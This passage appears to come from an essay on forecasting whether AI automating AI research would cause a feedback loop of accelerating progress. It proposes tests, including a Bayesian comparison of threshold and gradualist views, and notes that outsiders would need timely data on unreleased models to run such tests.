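Two further predictions could help test for a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. If gw is right, the fall in OpenAI's loss should slow during 2027 as the backlog runs out. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic sped up only because it was late to large-scale reinforcement learning, the company's new pace should hold steady. A second doubling of that pace, without faster growth in computation, would be hard to explain without the feedback loop.

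One result from a company that has fully automated its research could be stronger evidence than the whole record so far. Suppose supporters of the threshold view give a 50% chance that, within a year of full automation, one of the company's models will score 28 points higher on Epoch's index than the model before it, and gradualists give 5%. That gain would equal two years of progress at the recent rate. A gain that large would favour the threshold view by 10 to 1, and its absence would favour the gradualists by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or almost 2 to 1. The several years of smooth scores before the threshold were equally likely on both views, a ratio of 1.

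Outsiders might not see such a result in time. A company would have the model before anyone else could test it, and might redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's. To run the test, outsiders would need to know the scores of unreleased models, the amount of computation used to train them and the share of research that AI was doing, while the change was happening.
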